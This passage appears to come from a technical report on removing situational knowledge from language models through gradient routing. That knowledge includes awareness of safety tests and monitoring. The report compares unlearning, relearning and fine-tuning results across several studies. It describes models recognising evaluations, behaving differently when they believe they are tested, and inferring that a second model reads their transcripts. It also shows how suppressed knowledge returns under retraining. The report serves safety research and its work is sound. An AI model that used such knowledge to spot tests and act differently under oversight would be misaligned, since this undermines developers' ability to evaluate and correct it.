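To rule this out, Shilov and colleagues plotted the calibrated loss of every token in the biology test articles. Compared with the filtered models, the SGTM model had more tokens with moderately high losses and no large group with extreme losses. Its high average loss therefore comes from worse predictions across many tokens.

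With a GRAM module off, Roland and colleagues found concentrated losses in single sentences on virology, cybersecurity and nuclear physics. These resemble the pattern that worried Shilov and colleagues, but the filtered model showed the same pattern. Some concentration is expected, because even a model never trained on virology can predict words like "of" and "the". Concentrated losses are suspicious only if they are more concentrated than in a model trained without the subject.

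Roland and colleagues chose the sentences as illustrations. The pattern also appeared with MaxEnt, a post-hoc unlearning method that makes a model's predictions on target text as uncertain as possible, even though retraining mostly reverses MaxEnt's effects. So a token-by-token check can show which predictions got worse, but not whether the knowledge is gone.

The cybersecurity sentence, which happens to be about AI, defines the success rate of an attack that makes a model misclassify examples it would otherwise get right. The affected tokens included "instances" as well as "attack" and "misclassify", so the damage can reach fairly ordinary words. This is a small piece of evidence about text on AI, and it concerns the wording of a definition rather than a model's understanding of itself.

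### Turning a module up gradually

Roland and colleagues also tested settings between on and off. In the 800-million-parameter model, they multiplied one module's output by a weight t and kept the other modules off:

h_out = core(h_in) + t · module(h_in)

As t increased from 0 to 1, the compute ratio on the module's subject rose steadily to about 1 (0.98 for virology), while the ratio on general text stayed near 1. Adapters on a filtered model gave similar results, with a ratio of about 0.95 for virology.

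This is good evidence that the module accounts for the difference between the two versions of the model and that performance on general text doesn't depend on it. It doesn't show how much knowledge of the subject remains in the shared parameters when t is 0. The developer needs to compare the model with a filtered one to measure that.

Researchers could use the weight to study situational knowledge by running the same safety test at several values of t and checking whether the model's behaviour changes along with its knowledge. A gradual change would be harder to dismiss as an accident of one setting. A partial weight seems much less useful as a safeguard, since a model with a vague idea of how its developers test it might still act on that idea.

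### What removal costs

Shilov and colleagues express the cost of removal as a compute penalty, which is 1 minus the compute ratio. They trained four ordinary models, with 34 million to 254 million parameters, and fitted a curve to their final losses:

ℓ = α · C^(−β)

C is the training compute, estimated as 6 × parameters × tokens, and α and β are fitted numbers. A penalty of 38% means that an ordinary model would reach the same loss with 38% less compute. The table restates the earlier ratios for biology and its neighbours as penalties and adds the cost on general subjects:

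| Test articles | SGTM | Weak filter | Strict filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 99% | 95% | 96% |
| Medicine, chemistry, earth and environment | 38% | 7% | 67% |
| General subjects | 5% | −10% | −15% |

A high penalty is the goal for biology but a drawback for other subjects. The filters have negative penalties on general subjects because their models read more general text. With the same training budget, the weakly filtered model did as well on general subjects as an ordinary model with 10% more compute, while the SGTM model did as well as one with 5% less.

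Shilov and colleagues also give this last figure as 6%, and in one place attribute it to the computation needed to mask gradients. That explanation doesn't fit the measure, which depends on the final loss and not on how long each step took.

The 99% penalty for biology is less certain than it looks because it relies on extending the curve slightly beyond the models they trained. It corresponds to 1% of the largest model's compute, but the smallest model on the curve used about 1.8%, based on the training settings they report. The penalties also aren't directly comparable with Roland and colleagues' compute ratios, which come from the progress of a single model size during training.

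### The model before deletion

The SGTM model with full masking had a biology penalty of 85% before the deletion, so the 99% penalty afterward doesn't mean that the deletion removed a large body of knowledge.

The looser masks described earlier cut that penalty to 30%, but the penalty after deletion was only 88%, so the model kept more biology than the filtered models did. On other subjects, the undeleted model did about as well as an ordinary one, with a 3% penalty on neighbouring subjects and a 1% gain on general ones. Several settings differed between the two versions, including the number of neurons and the share of text in the confident general class, so it isn't clear how much each contributed.

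A developer should therefore measure the model both before and after deletion, especially in the experiment comparing versions with and without situational knowledge. Under full masking, the version that was supposed to understand its situation might barely understand it, and the two versions could behave alike for that reason. Researchers might then wrongly conclude that situational knowledge doesn't affect behaviour.

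### Why loss is a weak test

Shilov and colleagues call loss a proxy that may not reflect how a model performs on real tasks. Their models were too small for the usual tests of dangerous knowledge to be informative. Roland and colleagues consider loss a strong predictor of task performance but agree that it may be an incomplete measure.

The problem is worse for situational knowledge, because forgetting one important fact can barely change the average loss. Suppose a test set has a million tokens, and 100 of them depend on knowing that a second model reads every transcript. Forgetting this fact might raise the loss on each of those tokens by 3, but the average would rise by only 0.0003.

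A model may also predict text about AI badly and still recognise a test. A test might be an oddly tidy email with an obvious temptation in it, and a model that has lost the specialised vocabulary of safety-testing papers could still notice that the email looks artificial. Conversely, a model could predict those papers well without connecting them to itself.

### Questions about the model's situation

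Direct questions are a better start, and can reveal knowledge that remains after deletion. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) describes an attempt to move hazardous knowledge in an already pretrained model into removable experts. The test was WMDP, a set of four-option multiple-choice questions, so guessing gives 25%. With SGTM's masking rule alone, the model still answered 68.4% of the biology questions correctly after the removable experts were deleted. The rule keeps new target text out of the original experts but does not remove the knowledge already in them. Even with the full method, deletion left 30.5 to 36.6 points of the WMDP score in the remaining parameters, and removing them required a separate clean-up step.

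The format of the questions also affects the scores. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models did no better than chance on biology questions that required completing a statement, but somewhat better than chance on multiple-choice ones. They suspect that models learn general tricks for multiple-choice tests. A developer should use both formats and compare the scores with those of a filtered model.

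The closest existing question set for situational knowledge is the Situational Awareness Dataset, which covers seven components of situational awareness. One part has 400 questions about whether a prompt comes from testing or deployment. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) reproduces a question in which a user asks for a lecture on the critical path method, a project-planning technique. A developer could use this part to test whether the model can recognise its stage of development. The developer would also need separate questions about the particular tests, monitoring systems and model details in the target text, and machine learning questions that the model should still answer correctly.

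*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) found that such scores can drop when the wording or format of the prompts changes. Rewording the 400 questions neutrally made 13 of 36 models significantly less accurate. On prompts whose format, benchmark-like or casual, no longer indicated their purpose, one 9-billion-parameter model's score fell from 0.676 to 0.508, where guessing gives 0.5. The model had mostly been recognising the format, and a deletion aimed at knowledge of safety tests might not affect that ability.

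The choice of questions can also make a deletion look more successful than it was. In their work on EvalDetectBench, Li and colleagues found that questions chosen for one model could lower another model's score by up to 0.08. A developer should therefore choose the best questions again after the deletion. Li and colleagues also assume that models answer honestly, which neither they nor earlier researchers had tested. That assumption is questionable here because the concern is a model that hides what it knows.

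### Looking inside the model

Instead of asking the model, researchers can train a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* reports that probes could distinguish test prompts from deployment prompts in all six models examined, with scores above 0.7 at the best layer. In Nayan and colleagues' experiments, probes stayed above 0.98 on reworded prompts even when the models' own answers fell below chance, so a model that fails the questions may still represent the difference internally.

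But a successful probe doesn't prove that the model knows what a test is. Test prompts and ordinary requests differ in style, and a probe could probably separate them in a model that had never read about AI. If the probe works equally well on a filtered model, it may only be detecting style.

### Behavioural tests

What matters most is whether the model acts differently when it thinks someone is testing it. Nayan and colleagues measure this as the gap between a model's scores on the same task in two settings:

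gap = |S₁ − S₂|

One 8-billion-parameter model firmly refused 16.5% of harmful requests when the prompt presented the situation as real and 10.7% when it presented it as hypothetical, a gap of 5.8 points. A developer could measure this gap with the situational module on and off. If the gap shrank with the module off, the deleted knowledge probably contributed to it. Some of the gap could remain because a hypothetical request may simply seem less harmful.

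No single score can replace the others. Nayan and colleagues found only one significant correlation among 15 pairs of measures, though many of their models were poor at detecting tests, which would make any real relationship harder to find.

Berglund and colleagues' experiment with invented chatbots suggests a more precise test. Before pretraining, the developer could add descriptions of a fictional safety test to the target text, leaving some of them unlabeled. The fictional test might, for example, always mention a lighthouse and reward answers of exactly three sentences. The developer would later send prompts about lighthouses to the model with and without the removable parameters and count the three-sentence answers. If the model gave many more of them with the parameters than without, the deletion had removed knowledge that the model could act on, because neither a tidy writing style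 nor lucky guessing would explain the difference.

Existing routed models aren't suitable for most of these tests. Nayan and colleagues found that models with 2 billion parameters or fewer did little better than chance at detecting tests, so a low score from SGTM's 254-million-parameter model wouldn't show that the deletion had worked. Instruction tuning raised detection scores by 0.05 to 0.17, but the GRAM models weren't instruction-tuned. Ward and colleagues used models with 8 billion and 32 billion parameters, but they added removable adapters after pretraining, so the models kept everything they had already learned. A convincing test would need a model of at least several billion parameters, routed from the start of pretraining and then tuned to follow instructions.

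### Facts supplied in the prompt

Even a perfect deletion affects only what the model remembers. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 multiple-choice questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and asked them with and without the abstract in the prompt. Their filtered models did well when the prompt included the abstract. Shilov and colleagues expect the same of SGTM but didn't test it.

An AI research assistant would constantly encounter facts about its own situation. It may read in its instructions that it is an AI model, and the code it works on may contain the grading script for a safety test. A developer should therefore repeat the behavioural tests with such material in the prompt, to find out how little of it makes the model behave as it did before the deletion.

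O'Brien and colleagues blocked the use of supplied facts by adding circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's activations when the target subject comes up. The combined defence failed when they both fine-tuned the model and gave it the abstract. Circuit breaking would also be unsuitable for a research assistant, because a model that can't use a description of a safety test can't help improve the test. The developer would instead have to control what the assistant reads, for instance by keeping the protocols of its own tests out of the files it can open.

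## Recovery when the model is retrained on the removed material

The checks described so far don't change the model's parameters. A stricter check, called relearning, is to train the finished model on target text and see how quickly the knowledge comes back. If a few documents restore most of it, the developer probably only suppressed the knowledge and left it in the parameters. If the model needs about as much text as one that never saw the subject, the knowledge was probably gone.

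### Why suppressed knowledge returns quickly

Suppose a small model has to learn 100 unrelated facts, each with a right answer yᵢ of either 1 or −1. It stores each fact in its own parameter sᵢ and multiplies all of them by one common parameter g, so its prediction for fact i is g·sᵢ. The loss on a fact is

L = ½(g·sᵢ − yᵢ)²

This model can fail to give the answers because it is suppressed (every sᵢ is correct but g is 0) or because it is filtered (g is 1 but every sᵢ is 0). In both cases it predicts 0 for every fact.

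Next, we train each model for one step on the first fact only, with a step size of 0.5. In the suppressed model, the slope for g is −1, so g rises to 0.5 and all 100 predictions move halfway to the right answers. In the filtered model, s₁ moves halfway to its right answer and the other 99 predictions stay at 0.

Post-hoc unlearning can easily produce something like the suppressed model. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, tested three common methods, each of which trains a finished model to minimise a sum of two terms:

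- Gradient difference minimises −L_target + L_general, which makes predictions on target text worse while protecting general text.
- MaxEnt minimises L_uniform + L_general, where the first term pushes the model towards giving every token the same probability on target text.
- RMU minimises L_misdirect + L_preserve. The first term pushes the activations in certain layers towards a random direction on target text, and the second keeps the activations on general text close to their original values.

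None of these objectives refers to where the network stores the knowledge. A network can satisfy them by learning to recognise target text and disrupt its own answers, which takes a much smaller change than erasing every fact.

### Retraining on some facts and testing others

The amount of text needed for relearning is hard to interpret by itself. Deeb and Roger (2024) point out in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* that 50 steps of retraining means little without a baseline. Some methods also make a model harder to fine-tune, so slow relearning doesn't prove that the knowledge is gone.

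They start from a strict definition of removal. Take the question of whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. If Y is the right answer, θ the trained weights and U the unlearning method, then U has removed the information only if

I(U(θ); Y) = 0

Here I is mutual information, which measures how much one can learn about one quantity from another. The equation means that nobody could work out the answer from the weights by any method.

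Nobody can calculate this for a real network, so Deeb and Roger estimate it with an experiment. They collect facts that a model knows, such as the years of twentieth-century events, choosing ones where knowing some doesn't help it guess the others. They apply an unlearning method to all the facts, retrain the model on four fifths of them (628 questions) and test it on the remaining 157. The model can't learn the held-out facts from the retraining, so any it recovers must have remained in the weights after unlearning.

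Gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers were tested mainly on Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. For facts learned in pretraining, retraining restored accuracy on the held-out questions to at least 88% of its original level. This held for every method, at settings that kept the model useful for other tasks.

The 88% somewhat overstates how much knowledge survived, because it includes lucky guesses. If the original model answered 60% of four-option questions correctly, random guessing would get 25% right, which is 42% of the original's score. A model with 88% of the original's score would get about 53% right, which is roughly four fifths of the original's advantage over guessing.

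Deeb and Roger also found that unlearning looked more robust when they had taught the model the facts in a separate fine-tuning phase. Tests on facts added after pretraining may therefore overestimate how robust unlearning is.

A developer could adapt this design to situational knowledge, but invented facts would work better than real facts about AI development, because a model that relearns how one company tests its models can make a good guess about how another company does. The developer could extend the earlier lighthouse example to several hundred fictional safety tests, each with its own arbitrary details. After the deletion, the developer could retrain the model on most of the descriptions and ask it about the rest.

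### Distillation after unlearning

Lee and colleagues asked whether unlearning would survive retraining if it looked perfect from the model's outputs. They trained a 100-million-parameter model on equal amounts of English and Korean and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's predictions in both languages until the two models' predictions matched almost exactly.

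When both models were trained on Korean for 500 steps, the bilingual copy learned it much faster. The same happened in an arithmetic experiment on removing multiplication and division. A randomly initialised network trained to copy the same English-only model learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model itself. Since the two copies gave nearly the same predictions, the difference must have come from what was left in the bilingual model's weights.

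This result also applies to gradient routing. An ablated model could match a filtered model on every loss measurement in the previous section and still relearn the subject much faster, so a developer also needs to run the retraining test.

The fresh network's slow relearning suggested a way to make unlearning last. Lee and colleagues applied each of the three unlearning methods to a model, then used distillation, training a randomly initialised network of the same design to copy the unlearned model's outputs. The new network copied the behaviour without inheriting the old weights, where the suppressed knowledge could survive. It relearned the target much more slowly than the original unlearned model, in some cases almost as slowly as a model trained on filtered data.

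Distillation works better when the unlearning step before it has worked well. In the arithmetic experiment, distillation was less effective after RMU than after MaxEnt. RMU had left the model with 62% accuracy on the skills it was supposed to keep and 6.8% on those it was supposed to lose, compared with 80% and 1.3% for MaxEnt.

Training a new network from scratch is expensive, so they also tried damaging the unlearned model and repairing it by distillation. If θ is the unlearned model's parameters and N is random noise, the damaged model is

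(1 − α)θ + αβN

where α sets how much of the old model to discard and β sets the strength of the noise. At α = 0 the model is unchanged, and at α = β = 1 it is a fresh network. At its strongest setting, this method, called UNDO, was as robust as a model retrained from scratch with perfect filtering. It used 60–80% of the compute and needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data. That compute comes on top of the original training run, whereas routing requires only one run.

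The small number of labels is attractive for situational knowledge, but the new network learns from whatever the unlearned model still predicts well. If the unlearning covered research papers on safety tests but not fiction about deceptive machines, the new network would probably learn what the fiction contains. The languages and arithmetic skills in these experiments are also much easier to tell apart than situational knowledge and machine learning are.

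Post-hoc unlearning without distillation still has trouble with retraining. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) is a recent attempt to address the problem.

### Early results for gradient routing

The first retraining tests of gradient routing gave mixed results. In their experiment on children's stories, Cloud and colleagues retrained each model on 64 stories about trees. This test produced the earlier finding that the effect of filtering lasts longer than that of routing when every tree story is labeled, while the effect of routing lasts longer when some labels are missing. With full labels, retraining undid most of RMU's effect, and routing did no better than RMU after they corrected for the general damage routing had caused. Combining routing with RMU worked better than either alone.

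In the virology experiment, after the brief repair on web text, the researchers retrained the model on just two virology documents for twenty steps and recorded its lowest loss on other virology texts. That loss was still 0.182 higher than before the deletion, nearly six times the rise on web text.

This is modest evidence that the knowledge was gone. Two documents can't teach much virology, and there was no filtered model to show how much loss should remain after such a short retraining. Nearly 90% of the initial rise in virology loss also disappeared during the repair and retraining, though much of that rise was probably general damage.

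### How much text SGTM needs to relearn biology

Shilov and colleagues ran a much longer test on their Wikipedia models. They fine-tuned all the parameters on an even mix of biology and other text until the biology loss matched that of an ordinary model trained on everything. Each step contained about 260,000 biology tokens, while the whole training corpus held about 137 million.

| Model | Steps to recover | Biology tokens used | Share of the corpus's biology |
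|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model after RMU | 50 | 13 million | 10% |
| Weak filter | 325 | 85 million | 62% |
| Strict filter | 350 | 92 million | 67% |
| SGTM | 350 | 92 million | 67% |

The SGTM model needed seven times as much biology text as the RMU model to relearn the subject, which is strong evidence that the deletion did more than suppress the knowledge. But the comparison covers only one unlearning method, with one set of hyperparameters.

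The differences among the other three models are too small to rank them. Every step count is a multiple of 25, so the gap between the weak filter and SGTM may be a single measurement interval.

The shares in the last column make relearning look slower than it was. The batch size and number of steps imply that the ordinary model read about 5.1 billion tokens, or about 1.4 passes through the corpus, including roughly 190 million tokens of biology. The SGTM model caught up after about half that amount. It had a head start because it already knew English and a good deal of chemistry and medicine.

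### Is the SGTM model just worse at learning?

The SGTM model was slightly worse than the filtered models on general subjects, which might have slowed its relearning. To check this, Shilov and colleagues repeated the retraining with versions of the filtered models saved earlier in training, at step 8,500 of 9,689 for the weak filter and step 8,000 for the strict one. They chose these versions because their loss on general subjects was about the same as SGTM's or slightly higher.

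The SGTM model relearned biology in about the same number of steps as the weakly filtered model, and its biology loss stayed higher than the strictly filtered model's for roughly the first 100 steps. General damage therefore doesn't explain why the SGTM model took so much longer to relearn biology than the RMU model.

At the start of retraining, SGTM's biology loss fell faster than the weakly filtered model's, and then the two followed the same path. Shilov and colleagues take this as a sign that SGTM removed some of the biology only superficially. SGTM started with the higher loss, so the knowledge that returned quickly seems to be what it had removed beyond the weak filter. But a model that starts with a higher loss may also improve faster at first for other reasons, so it is unclear how much of the removal was superficial.

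For situational knowledge, the quick early recovery could matter more than the total of 92 million tokens, because a model can recognise a safety test without regaining everything it once knew about AI development.

### Retraining GRAM on a small sample

Roland and colleagues simulated someone retraining the model with much less text. For each removed subject, they retrained a copy of the model on 512 sequences of 1,024 tokens, about 0.5 million tokens in all. In the 800-million-parameter experiment, this was about 1.3% of the subject's training text. They trained for up to 200 passes through the sample and kept the version with the lowest loss on text outside it.

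GRAM and the adapters resisted this retraining about as well as the filtered models did. MaxEnt had made the model much worse at the removed subjects, but retraining reversed most of the effect.

A smaller test on the children's stories gives exact figures. This time they retrained for 75 steps on 128 sequences from each removed topic. The table shows the compute ratio on those topics before and after retraining, and how much of the gap between the first figure and the ordinary model's ratio of 1 the retraining closed:

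| Method | Before retraining | After retraining | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.77 | 0.86 | 38% |
| Filtering | 0.78 | 0.87 | 41% |
| Adapters on a filtered model | 0.69 | 0.77 | 27% |
| MaxEnt | 0.84 | 0.98 | 89% |

Models trained with GRAM and models trained on filtered data recover almost equally. The filtered models had never seen the removed topics, so their recovery shows how much a model can learn from the retraining sample alone. The adapters look best on this test, but their underlying model was also worse at general stories.

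GRAM's robustness depends on its auxiliary spread. The ratio after retraining was 0.78 with a spread of 0, where target text never updated the shared parameters, and 0.97 with a spread of 1, about the same as MaxEnt. This supports using a low auxiliary spread in a module for situational knowledge.

Core robustness had a smaller effect. Raising it from 0 to 1 lowered the post-retraining ratio from 0.90 to 0.83, but the highest setting also made the model clearly worse at general stories with its modules off. A developer worried about relearning may therefore want to set core robustness somewhat above zero, even if the deployed model will never use the module.

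### Larger models and a fixed sample

In the experiments with models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, retraining recovered less of the removed subjects in larger models. This was true of GRAM, adapters and filtering.

The design of the test explains at least part of this trend. Larger models trained on more text, but the retraining sample stayed at about 0.5 million tokens. The sample therefore fell from about 22% of the training corpus's text on a subject for the smallest model to about 0.2% for the largest. Roland and colleagues say they expected less recovery in larger models for this reason. Retraining every model on the same percentage of a subject's text would help show whether removal itself becomes more durable with size.

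A fixed sample is still a reasonable test for some threats. For example, the number of documents that describe a particular safety benchmark doesn't grow when a developer trains a larger model. But the compute ratio is relative to an ordinary model of the same size, so a falling ratio doesn't show that a fixed set of documents becomes less dangerous.

### The filtered model as the ceiling

At best, gradient routing produces a model that relearns the removed material about as slowly as one that never saw it. This requires perfect labels and the strictest settings, under which deletion leaves what is in effect a model trained on filtered data. Shilov and colleagues don't expect SGTM to outperform perfect filtering.

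If a routed model relearns even more slowly than this, it probably has some other damage. But it can relearn more slowly than a model trained on data from a real filter, because a real filter misses some of the target text and the model trained on that data learns from it. In the Wikipedia experiment, even the strict filter may have left some biology in articles on other subjects, so 92 million tokens is only a rough estimate of the ceiling.

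The ceiling can be high for a large technical subject. The filtered models that O'Brien and colleagues trained still resisted after 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on text about biological threats. That is far more steps than in the SGTM test, although the amount of text per step can differ between experiments. However, Roland and colleagues cite the same work when they warn that filtered models should partly recover if someone retrains them with much more text or compute.

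The ceiling is probably much lower for situational knowledge. To relearn biology to its original level, a model must learn an enormous number of facts, but a few sentences can explain that developers test models before release and that a second model reads the transcripts. A filtered model has no special resistance to learning these facts when it reads them.

The model may need repeated training on the removed material before it can use it. Berglund and colleagues' models began to succeed with 300 paraphrases of each chatbot's description, which is still very little text compared with the 92 million tokens in the biology test.

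A developer who removes situational knowledge in pretraining would therefore also have to keep target text out of every later stage of training. Where that isn't possible, they could route that text into a new set of removable parameters, as Ward and colleagues did with cheating, and delete those parameters before deployment.

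## Fine-tuning on machine learning material

An AI research assistant would need further training on papers, textbooks and code about machine learning. That training could bring back its situational knowledge in three ways:

- The new text may state the facts, as a paper on safety testing does.
- The new text may imply the facts, and the model may infer them.
- The new text may revive traces of the facts that remained in the shared parameters after the deletion.

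Gradient routing can confine facts stated in the fine-tuning material to removable parameters if the developer keeps using it during fine-tuning, and a well-routed model should retain few traces of removed knowledge that fine-tuning could restore. It is much harder to stop the assistant from inferring facts about its situation, because it would reason from the machine learning knowledge it needs for its work. The removal of specific facts, such as the scoring rules of one safety test, could therefore last, but the assistant would probably relearn that developers train and test models like it.

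That answer is based on experiments with other topics. No published experiment appears to have routed situational knowledge, or to have fine-tuned a routed model on text closely related to the knowledge removed from it. *Selective modularity*, a research agenda posted on LessWrong, suggests that developers might use gradient routing to build incapacities into a model, such as a lack of situational awareness. Roland and colleagues don't know whether post-training would strengthen or weaken the separation that GRAM creates, and their blog post lists how to instruction-tune a GRAM model as a question for future research.

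### What the developer controls

The retraining tests in the previous section simulate an attacker who has only the finished model and trains it on target text. Here the developer does the fine-tuning and wants the model to learn about machine learning without learning about its own situation. The developer can choose which passages to include and which parameters each passage updates. The developer also still has the removable parameters and can delete them before or after fine-tuning. Publishing the model's weights ends this control, because anyone can then fine-tune the model on anything.

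Controlling the data helps only to a limited extent. Suppose 0.5% of a 250-million-token machine learning corpus describes how developers test or monitor models. That is 1.25 million tokens, and a classifier with 98% recall would miss 25,000 of them, enough for 300 descriptions of about 80 tokens each. In Berglund and colleagues' experiments, models began to act on descriptions in their training data at 300 paraphrases.

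Fine-tuning on documents is also a standard way to give a model new beliefs. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) describes the usual procedure as fine-tuning an instruction-tuned model on synthetic documents. A model fine-tuned on a real paper about a safety test would presumably learn about the test in the same way, even if the developer had included the paper only for its statistics.

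### Deleting before or after fine-tuning

The two-parameter model shows why the order matters. Its prediction is s + r, the right answer is 1, and the step size is 0.5. Suppose routed pretraining has stored the whole fact in the removable parameter, so that s = 0 and r = 1.

If the developer deletes r and then fine-tunes on a document that states the fact, the error starts at 1. The first step raises s to 0.5, the next raises it to 0.75, and later steps bring it closer to 1. The shared parameter learns the fact just as it would have if pretraining had never covered it.

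If the developer leaves r in place during fine-tuning, the prediction is already right, so the slope for s, which is s + r − 1, equals 0. s therefore stays at 0 however often the document appears. Deleting r afterwards returns the prediction to 0.

*Gradient routing is better than pretraining filtering* (Nardo, 2025) makes the same argument about mislabelled text in pretraining, and a commenter on the post called that argument the main crux.

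As with absorption, the protection depends on how fully r encodes the fact. If r is 0.9, one unmasked step leaves 0.05 in s. Freezing r would make this worse, because s would then supply the whole missing 0.1.

For a new fact, such as the protocol of a test designed after pretraining, r starts at 0 and offers no protection. Half the fact would survive the deletion unless a mask kept it out of s. The developer therefore has to label new situational facts and route them during fine-tuning, even if the deletion happens after fine-tuning.

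Using the original module for this would be better than adding fresh removable parameters to a model that has already lost that module. A fresh module contains none of the old facts, so if an unlabelled document repeated one, s would immediately learn half of it.

SGTM's rule for general text could cancel the protection. If the developer treated the entire machine learning corpus as general text, the module would be off, and the shared parameters would learn from every statement about safety tests in the corpus.

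### The cost of leaving the module on

Leaving r on during fine-tuning can cause the model to lose useful knowledge later. If the new text teaches a programming skill that neither parameter has, each parameter learns half of it, and deleting r removes the half that r learned.

As in SGTM, training on some of the text with r off solves this problem. If the developer keeps alternating between steps with r on and r off, s approaches 1 and r approaches 0, so the deletion no longer harms the skill. But the text used with r off has to be free of situational facts, and only a careful check could establish that.

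Ward and colleagues include steps of this kind, which they call anchor updates, when they route during reinforcement learning. Leaving them out made no significant difference in the arithmetic puzzle. In two of the six simpler environments, it reduced performance on the intended task almost to zero, and in a third it reduced performance below the starting model's. A developer therefore couldn't assume that a research assistant would keep its new skills without anchor updates.

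For supervised fine-tuning, Ward and colleagues drew the anchor examples from a random 1% of the unlabelled data, which contained some cheating. They consider a little unwanted material tolerable in this setting because the training data is fixed. In reinforcement learning the model produces its own training data, so a habit rewarded during anchor updates can become more common as training continues. Even in supervised fine-tuning, a little unwanted material may do more harm when the goal is to confine facts rather than habits, since a handful of documents can describe a whole test.

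### Reviving old traces

Ordinary fine-tuning can restore suppressed abilities even when the new text is unrelated to them. *Exclusive Unlearning* (2026) presents a method that makes a model forget everything outside one chosen domain. After the researchers fine-tuned such a model on only 400 general instruction examples, attacks meant to elicit harmful answers succeeded about 40% of the time. They interpret this as a sign that the method had suppressed the harmful abilities without fully erasing them.

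Related text may be especially good at reversing unlearning. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) summarises an experiment by Hu and colleagues in which small amounts of harmless, loosely related text restored the earlier behaviour of models that had undergone unlearning. For an AI research assistant, ordinary machine learning papers would be this kind of text.

A standard approximation helps to explain the effect. A small training step on text A changes the loss on text B by about

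ΔL_B ≈ −η · (∇L_A · ∇L_B)

where η is the step size. The dot means that one multiplies the two lists of slopes entry by entry and adds up the results. If learning A and learning B require similar changes to the parameters, the sum is positive and training on A also teaches B. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* uses a related measure in its explanation of Hu and colleagues' result, but only for knowledge that a model acquired in fine-tuning. Situational knowledge would come mostly from pretraining.

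In a routed model, what matters is the loss on target text after r is gone, so only the slopes for the shared parameters count:

ΔL_target ≈ −η · (∇ₛL_ML · ∇ₛL_target)

Here L_ML is the loss on the machine learning text, and the second list of slopes describes the model without r. The developer can't mask ∇ₛL_ML, because the assistant has to learn from that text. But leaving r on during fine-tuning should make ∇ₛL_ML smaller wherever r already helps predict the text, which would include the sentences most closely related to the target.

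Routing during pretraining should also leave less knowledge for fine-tuning to restore. In the earlier model with 100 facts, a single parameter g suppressed them all, and raising it restored them all. A routed model that never stored the facts in its shared parameters has no parameter like g that could restore them.

Even traces too weak to affect a model's usual answers can matter. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) studied a model fine-tuned to match biological terms with their code numbers. The model also improved on some pairs outside the fine-tuning data, and the strongest predictor of which pairs improved was latent knowledge, meaning knowledge the model had but did not reliably show. By analogy, a question-and-answer test right after the deletion might miss traces that later fine-tuning would bring out.

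The one early result for a routed model comes from a forum discussion of the paper that Turner supervised. One of its authors described retraining the virology model after the deletion, 12 times with different data, on its original training mixture, which included some virology. The loss on web text returned almost to its earlier level, while the loss on virology stayed about 0.1 above its own. The deletion clearly made some lasting difference, but without a filtered model for comparison it is hard to say how much of the knowledge was gone.

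### The closest test of the order

The best evidence on the order of deletion comes from *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, which tried to move hazardous knowledge in pretrained models into removable experts. The researchers added eight experts to each layer, copied from the original experts used most often for hazardous text relative to general text. They trained the new experts to take over the hazardous subject, deleted them, and then applied a light round of RMU to the original experts.

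The researchers then fine-tuned the model on 250 million tokens of instruction examples with the life-science material removed. In one version the new experts stayed deleted, while in another they were put back for the fine-tuning and deleted again at the end. For comparison, the researchers applied the same RMU to the original model, which had no added experts, and fine-tuned that. The table shows the percentage of WMDP biology questions each model answered correctly, where guessing gives 25%.

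| Model | Deleted, before fine-tuning | Deleted first, then fine-tuned | Fine-tuned, then deleted | RMU alone, then fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 32.4 | 63.0 | 42.8 | 78.8 |
| Intern-S2 | 29.6 | 64.6 | 55.0 | 81.0 |
| Gemma 4 | 33.6 | 55.7 | 41.3 | 71.5 |

Deleting last reduced the rebound by about two thirds in Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4, but by only about a quarter in Intern-S2. It lowered scores on cybersecurity questions by 1.7 to 8.6 points compared with deleting first. In the biology experiments, deleting last lowered scores on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, by only 0.5 to 1.2 points.

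The two-parameter model suggests a reason for the weaker result in Intern-S2. The removable experts in Intern-S2 seem to have held less knowledge, which would have left the rest of the network more to relearn. With the new experts in place before fine-tuning, Intern-S2 answered only 61.9% of the biology questions correctly, compared with 83.4% for the original model. For Qwen3.5 the figures were 80.8% and 83.2%. Three models are too few to confirm this explanation.

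The researchers didn't use gradient masks during this fine-tuning. They say the router sends text about the target subject to the removable experts, so those experts receive most of the updates. This can't fully explain the biology results, since the data was supposed to contain no life-science text. The RMU step may have slightly damaged the model's handling of other text, and with the removable experts back in place, there may have been less pressure to undo that damage.

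This experiment mainly tests revival. A machine learning corpus would also state and imply facts about the model's situation, so deleting first could do worse with that corpus than it did in this experiment. But these models had learned the hazardous material in ordinary pretraining and kept much of it in their original experts. A model routed from the start should have fewer traces, so it should rebound less whichever order the developer chooses. The researchers used a single random seed throughout, but most of the biology differences are so large that chance is unlikely to explain them.

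### When the model works it out

A model can infer a forbidden fact that no document contains. Suppose one paper explains that companies train assistants on human ratings, and another explains that they test assistants before release. If the model's instructions describe it as an assistant made by a company, it can conclude that people have probably rated and tested it, even though no labeller would have found that statement in the corpus.

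Models have long been able to draw some conclusions of this kind. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) describes a prompted model whose answers suggested that its training data contained enough information about OpenAI for it to infer plausible properties of a model hosted there. In experiments by Berglund and colleagues, models combined facts about an invented chatbot and its maker that appeared in separate documents.

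Leaving the module on during fine-tuning might stop the shared parameters from storing such a conclusion, because the module would already supply it. The model could still reach the same conclusion later, while it is working, because after the deletion it would still know the premises, which are ordinary facts about machine learning. The developer could route the premises to the module too, but deleting the module would then remove them as well.

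The assistant's tasks would supply further premises. *Situational awareness is mostly here to stay*, a forum post, gives the example of a model that knows it is editing the fine-tuning code for an internal deployment of Claude. Its author thinks developers can do little about situational awareness outside evaluations and a few real-world settings. The post is an informal argument, but its example resembles a research assistant's daily work.

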